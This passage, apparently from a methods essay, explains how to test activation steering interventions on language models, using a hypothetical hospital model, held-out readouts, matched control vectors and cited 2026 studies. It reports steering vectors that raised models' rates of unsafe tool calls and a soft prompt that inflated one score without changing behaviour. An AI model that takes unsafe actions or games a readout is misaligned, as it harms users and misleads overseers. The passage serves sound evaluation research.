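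For the hospital, the ability to protect is telling urgent cases from minor ones. A vector that made every patient seem urgent would raise the cautious letter's share, the reply ratings and the probe score, and might even reduce risky prescriptions. The engineers could therefore train for caution only on urgent cases and add a penalty for changing the model's replies to minor ones:

L(v) = Σ_i w_i L_i(v; urgent cases) + λ E_{x minor}[D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ P_v(· | x))]

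P is the original model's distribution over next tokens and P_v is the steered model's. A fixed vector adds the same shift to every case, so it may be unable to keep both terms of the loss low. A high loss after training would then suggest that the hospital needs a different kind of intervention, such as one that acts only when the patient's symptoms look serious.

### The cost in evidence

Once engineers train on a readout, they can no longer use it as evidence that the model has changed more broadly. If the hospital trains the model on its tool calls, safer prescriptions for new patients will show that the training worked, but not that the model is more cautious in any other way. This could be taken as a reason to train on as few readouts as possible.

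This does not seem to hold in the linear model. Suppose the hospital has ten readouts with separate private directions, and the noise in each test readout is independent and equally large. Training on more readouts leaves fewer for testing but produces a larger gain in each of those. The strength of the evidence is proportional to the gain times the square root of the number of test readouts.

| Trained readouts | Test readouts | Gain in each test | Gain × √(number of tests) |
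|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Training on about half of the readouts gives the strongest evidence, and it produces a much better intervention than training on one. The exact split depends on the invented weights, and the calculation treats all ten readouts as interchangeable. In practice, one test that uses a new route can provide more evidence than several that resemble the training readouts.

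The engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by leaving out one readout at a time, as Liu and colleagues did with their image classifiers. With five readouts, they would train five vectors on four readouts each, test each vector on the readout it omitted, and then train the final vector on all five. This tests the training procedure rather than the final vector. If the readouts have separate private directions, the estimate is slightly too low, since the omitted readouts gain 3.1 and a new one would gain 3.6 from the final vector. If all five share the format channel, the estimate is far too high, since the omitted readouts gain 6.9 and a written reply would gain only 1.5 from the final vector. Leaving out a whole route at a time is safer, if the hospital has enough routes.

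The objection is weaker when the readouts are themselves the behaviour of interest. According to the welfare proposal, if functional welfare consists of a broad range of behaviours, an intervention that reliably improves all of them has improved welfare, even if researchers trained on every one. Similarly, a hospital that uses its model only to draft medication plans could reasonably train on plans and test on new patients. But the hospital's chat model will be asked questions that no readout covers, and the engineers need some evidence about how it will handle them. They should be willing to train on tool calls if nothing else makes the prescriptions safer, provided they first find another readout with a different route to replace tool calls in the final test.

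## Testing a finished intervention on readouts it never saw

The hospital's engineers can test a finished intervention on readouts they haven't used to find out whether it changes more than the readout it was trained on. Anyone judging their report should check that they froze the intervention before the test and that the unmodified model could do the task behind each readout. The engineers should also test every readout on the same new patients and compare the intervention with other changes of the same size.

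### Freezing the intervention

Engineers freeze an intervention by writing down the vector, layer, token positions, strength and scoring rules, and then changing none of them, even if the results are disappointing. Raj shows why this matters. Under the strictest limit, accuracy could fall by at most 1 percentage point on each of three benchmarks, and 24 steering settings passed on the questions used for selection. On new questions, 23 of them still shifted the target behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Choosing the strongest setting that just passes favours settings that did well on the selection questions by chance. Raj also applied the limit to the lower end of a confidence interval, so even a harmless vector could fail by chance.

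A report may call a test "held-out" even though the researchers refitted part of the intervention on the test items. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, swapped the correct option with a wrong one in multiple-choice questions, then edited a few places inside Qwen3-4B to restore the original answer scores. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the edits reached 0.992 on new humanities questions and 0.987 on new science questions, but Zhang had recalculated the strengths of the edits from the new questions' target scores, keeping only the places fixed. When Zhang froze the whole intervention, recovery fell to 0.021 and 0.024. The refitted result shows that the places are reusable, but someone using the model on a new question wouldn't have the target scores needed to refit the strengths.

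Freezing doesn't always have this effect. On a sentiment task, Zhang's frozen edits recovered 0.942 of the change on average, but the standard deviation across eight runs was 0.535, so single runs were often far from the target. All of these tests used new inputs with the same readout, so they couldn't have revealed an artifact.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) built vectors that raise or lower the rate at which a model proposes unsafe tool calls in response to harmful requests. They chose the vectors' strengths by counting proposed calls, then tested the unchanged vectors on a new readout, the share of runs with a harmful action, using 400 tasks in simulated environments that carried out the calls. That share rose from 28.5% to 67.5% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 33.3% to 51.3% in Ministral-3-8B. A vector meant to make Llama-3.1-8B safer lowered it from 59.5% to 41.5%. Two other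 effects were too small to tell from zero. This is good evidence that the effects carry over from proposed to completed actions, though the team had used these tasks in earlier screening and a single AI judge scored the runs.

### Checking that each readout can respond

A readout is uninformative if the unmodified model can't do the task it measures, which is why Gao and colleagues tested whether their models understood each new lettering. It is also uninformative if the score is already at its floor or ceiling. Bonás and colleagues looked for a strength that would make two Qwen models safer, but the unsteered models had made no relevant calls in 340 replies, so the researchers set the strength to zero. Reporting "no change" for these models would be accurate, but it would give no evidence about the vector's effect.

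The engineers can check for both problems with a positive control, a change they already expect to alter the behaviour. The hospital could add "Be cautious, and refer patients early" to the system prompt. If this instruction doesn't change a readout, a vector probably won't either. To confirm that an intervention could pass their tests, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, used a vector that makes a model continue English text in French.

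The engineers should then run every readout on the same new patients, with and without the intervention. Otherwise a gap between letters and written replies might only mean that one test had easier patients. The number of independent cases matters more than the number of replies. Bonás and colleagues collected 800 replies per condition, but these came from 40 scenarios in 19 groups of related requests, each repeated in five languages and four random samples. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole groups. Treating the 800 replies as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

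### Controls of the same size

If the intervention adds αv to a hidden state, a control adds αc, where c has the same norm as v but a different source. Engineers choose c based on the doubt they want to settle.

| Control vector | Doubt it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Would any push of this size do the same? | Almost any meaningful vector can beat it |
| Built from the same examples with shuffled labels | Would any vector from these examples do the same? | It may point nearly the same way as the real vector |
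| Built only from the readout's gradient | Could a vector succeed just by exploiting this readout? | It doesn't show whether the real vector does so |
| Built for a simpler trait | Does the vector change something broader? | Someone has to think of the trait |

Random vectors often have little effect. At Raj's 109 frozen settings, their average effect was close to zero. In the three larger models that Bonás and colleagues tested, random vectors changed the rate of unsafe calls by at most 1.63 percentage points. But in Llama-3.1-8B, three random vectors each lowered that rate by 10 to 15 points, so an engineer who tried only one of them might have reported a safety improvement.

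The random control can also change which result looks stronger. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards and away from one kind of story event. At the highest strength, a random vector lowered the rate of these events by 7.8 points. Compared with this control, steering towards the events raised the rate by 33.9 points and steering away lowered it by 24.9. Compared with no steering, steering towards them raised it by about 26 points and steering away lowered it by about 33. A report should therefore give both comparisons.

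The number of control vectors limits the strength of the conclusion. If the real vector beats all B controls, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), the smallest possible. Luo and colleagues first planned 100 controls of each of three kinds, with a threshold of 0.01. After correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have passed. They raised the number to 320.

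Beating random vectors is a fairly weak test of an intervention vector, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are nearly at right angles to it. Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. It beat all 320 random vectors, which had 26% of its effect on average. But quite different vectors, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it, had 73% of its effect.

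Shuffled labels give a harder test. Let d_i be the difference between the hidden states for the two answers in pair i. The control keeps these differences but flips the sign of each one at random before averaging them. This should remove the concept, but Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of their shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. If the differences all lie roughly along one line, any signed average of them lies along that line too, and rescaling it to the original length produces something close to v or −v. They estimate the typical size of the similarity as

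√(Σ_i (d_i·u)² / Σ_i |d_i|²)

where u is the direction of the real vector. More pairs don't reduce this, because both sums grow together. Four of the 320 shuffled vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had a similarity above 0.8 with it. A report that uses this control should therefore also give the similarities.

In *PRISM*, Bonás and colleagues transferred a vector from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B using a linear map between the two models' hidden states. The vector raised the rate of unsafe calls by 27.5 points, from 4.4% to 31.9%. A vector of the same length from shuffled labels raised it even more, by 46.5 points.

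The vector's length can't explain this, since random vectors of the same length changed the rate by at most half a point. But Bonás and colleagues made only one shuffled vector for each model, and this one may have pointed towards the behaviour by chance. A vector fitted directly in the larger model, at the same length, had almost the same effect (45.8 points). In the two other large models, shuffled vectors didn't raise the rate at all. When the researchers reversed the vectors to make Llama-3.1-70B safer, the real one reduced the rate by 35.2 points and the shuffled one by 17.6. The shuffled result is a good reason to doubt that the 27.5-point rise depended on the labels, but many more shuffles would be needed to settle it.

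Their control for a simpler trait is more worrying. They built vectors from whether the model called any tool, safe or unsafe. In the smaller models, these vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the vectors for unsafe calls. In Qwen3.5-9B, the vector for any tool call raised the unsafe rate by 72.5 points, while the vector for unsafe calls raised it by 76.5. The intervention may mostly make the model more willing to use tools when it would otherwise refuse. Similarly, the hospital should compare its caution vector with one for long replies or for refusals.

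Shih and colleagues also found that comparing a steering vector only with a random one could make it look better than it was. In Qwen, their steering vector had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of the same length, but three more structured comparison vectors had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, the steering vector had an effect of 0.824, and no comparison vector exceeded 0.085.

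We should expect a vector built from a readout's gradient to do best on that readout, as Gao and colleagues' gradient vector did on answer letters. Comparing vectors on held-out readouts is more useful. If the hospital's vector improves written replies and the gradient vector doesn't, the hospital's vector must contain something that a score based on letters alone doesn't reward.

Two vectors of equal length may still disrupt the model by different amounts. In Qwen3.5-27B, the shuffled vector lowered accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by 25 points, and the real one lowered it by about 2. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted each control until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, as measured by

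E_x[D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ P_c(· | x))]

where P is the unmodified model's distribution over next tokens and P_c is the distribution with the control vector. Raj used a similar control, and the real vectors still did much better.

### Reading a table of readouts

The engineers need a common scale to compare a letter probability with a rating from 0 to 4. Gao and colleagues subtract the effect of random vectors, then divide the average change by its standard deviation across test items. On this scale, their vectors scored 4.94 with the original letters and 0.00 when A and C swapped meanings. But a tiny change can score high if it is nearly the same for every item. The hospital would do better to divide the average change by the standard deviation of the unmodified model's scores across patients, so that 1 means a change as large as the usual difference between patients.

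The table gives invented results for 200 new patients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for medication plans come only from the 30 patients who might need a drug. Before the test, the engineers decided that a gain below 0.25 would be too small to matter.

| Change to the model | A/B letter (trained) | Written replies | Medication plans | Urgency probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
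| Written instruction (positive control) | 1.2 (1.1 to 1.3) | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.1) | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) | 0.5 (0.4 to 0.6) |
| Soft prompt | 2.0 (1.9 to 2.1) | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) |
| Weak steering vector | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.6) | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.2) |
| Strong steering vector | 0.8 (0.7 to 0.9) | 0.7 (0.5 to 0.9) | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.4) | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) |

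The written instruction moved the replies by 0.75 for every 1.0 on the letters. The soft prompt gained 2.0 on the letters, so if it worked the same way, it should gain roughly 1.5 in the replies. The measured interval for its gain in the replies has an upper end of 0.2, which is far below 1.5 and below the smallest gain that matters. The replies can respond, since the instruction moved them, so the soft prompt's gain on the letters is a readout-specific artifact.

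The weak steering vector has a similar row of small numbers, but here the engineers can't draw that conclusion. Its gain of 0.2 on the letters predicts a gain of only 0.15 in the replies. The interval from −0.1 to 0.3 includes both that prediction and zero, so the vector was too weak for this test. The engineers could have planned a series of strengths in advance and checked whether the replies improved as the letter score rose. If the effect were an artifact, the letter score would keep rising while the replies stayed flat. If they add a higher strength only after seeing the table, they need new patients to test it.

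A score that rises steadily with an intervention's strength isn't enough by itself to show that the intervention works. In Zhang's refusal experiments, the score rose with every increase in strength in all 48 runs, but none of the interventions came close enough to the target at its normal strength or passed the test of reversing the effect.

Medication plans are a noisy readout, as the wide intervals in every row show. The interval for the soft prompt rules out the gain of about 1.3 predicted from the instruction, but not a useful gain of 0.5. Halving the width of the intervals would require about four times as many patients who might need a drug.

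The scorer can add uncertainty that these intervals don't include. When Bonás and colleagues had two AI judges rate 952 replies from Llama-3.1-70B, the judges' ratings differed on 59% of them. The vector reduced unsafe calls by 12.4 points according to one judge and 38.6 according to the other. Both results suggest that the vector helped, but they leave the size of the benefit uncertain, which would matter to the hospital.

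A ceiling effect produces a different pattern. Suppose the unmodified model's plans had been safe for 29 of the 30 patients. Even a perfect intervention could improve only one plan, so the written instruction would also score close to zero. The engineers would then need harder cases, because adding more patients of the same kind would only make the estimate of a near-zero effect more precise.

To show that a readout stayed the same, engineers first have to choose a margin of change that they consider unimportant, then check that the whole interval lies within it. An interval that includes zero isn't enough. Bonás and colleagues used a margin of 7 points to compare two ways of labelling their data, and all five differences fell within it. They added the margin after seeing the main results, so they describe this analysis as exploratory.

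### When the readouts disagree

The strong steering vector improved the written replies and the medication plans but left the urgency probe unchanged. The engineers should first check which layer the probe reads. If it reads layer 12 and they add the vector at layer 20, the probe's score on the patient's description can't change, even if the model's behaviour does.

If the probe reads from a later layer, the result has two plausible explanations. The vector may make the model act cautiously without making it treat the case as more urgent, or the probe may read a copy of the information that the replies don't use. Both are consistent with the claim that the model behaves more cautiously, because that claim is about replies and plans. The result would weaken a claim that the model has become better at recognising emergencies.

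Changing only one readout counts against an intervention when other ways of changing the behaviour change both. The soft prompt fails for this reason. If the written instruction, fine-tuning and several unrelated vectors also changed only the letters or only the replies, the engineers should question whether the two measure the same behaviour. They might then report "choosing cautious options" and "writing cautious advice" separately. They should write this rule down before the test, since it's tempting to blame the readout whenever a favourite intervention fails.

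Luo and colleagues tested their vector against sycophancy on 64 facts, with a user who stated each fact wrongly and a user who stated it correctly. In Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they used two scores based on the probabilities of prepared answers. The vector raised both scores in both models when the user was wrong, but in three of the four combinations of model and score, it also lowered the score when the user was right. A vector that made the model more truthful shouldn't do that, but one that made it contradict people would. Testing only mistaken users would not have distinguished between these two effects.

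Only Qwen's score for choosing between complete answers passed with both kinds of user. But when three people rated the models' written replies, Qwen corrected mistaken users only 1.6 points more often than before, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek, which had failed on the choice score, corrected them 17.2 points more often, with no clear loss when the user was right. This suggests that the choice score is a poor guide to what these models write, though the evidence is limited to 64 facts and replies cut off at 64 tokens. An automatic judge could not replace the human raters because it failed the accuracy check that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

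### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gao and colleagues also set standards for two claims that fall between claims about a score and claims about written replies. Researchers who claim that a vector follows the meaning of an answer should freeze the vector and change the letters, symbols and row order. Those who claim that it acts selectively should test it on pairs of situations that differ only in the detail that matters, such as the same chest pain with and without breathlessness.

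The table extends their scheme to actions and to the behaviour as a whole. Every row is for a frozen intervention tested on new items, with controls of the same size.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Only the trained readout has been tested, and it beats random vectors | The intervention moves this score |
| The gain follows the answer's meaning when the letters and rows change | The intervention affects which answer the model chooses, whatever its label |
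| Urgent cases change and closely matched minor ones don't | The intervention acts selectively |
| Independently scored replies change | The intervention changes what the model writes |
| Completed tool calls change | The intervention changes what the model does in that environment |
| Replies, actions and other held-out readouts all change, roughly as they do under a positive control | The intervention changes the behaviour, as far as these readouts cover it |
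| The trained readout rises, but a held-out readout that responds to the positive control stays within the preset margin | The effect doesn't carry over to that readout |
| The interval for a held-out readout includes both zero and a useful gain | No claim about that readout |

The hospital can therefore say that its soft prompt changes which letter the model picks. If it has also tested the strong vector on cases with minor complaints, it can tell its doctors that this vector makes the model's advice and medication plans more cautious. For the weak vector, it should report only the small gain on letters.

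Bonás and colleagues showed that three of their frozen vectors changed what models did in simulated environments, which is more than most steering experiments establish. Their evidence that the vectors act specifically on unsafe behaviour is weaker, because in Llama-3.1-70B a vector for calling any tool raised the rate of unsafe calls by 41.4 points, more than the transferred vector did.
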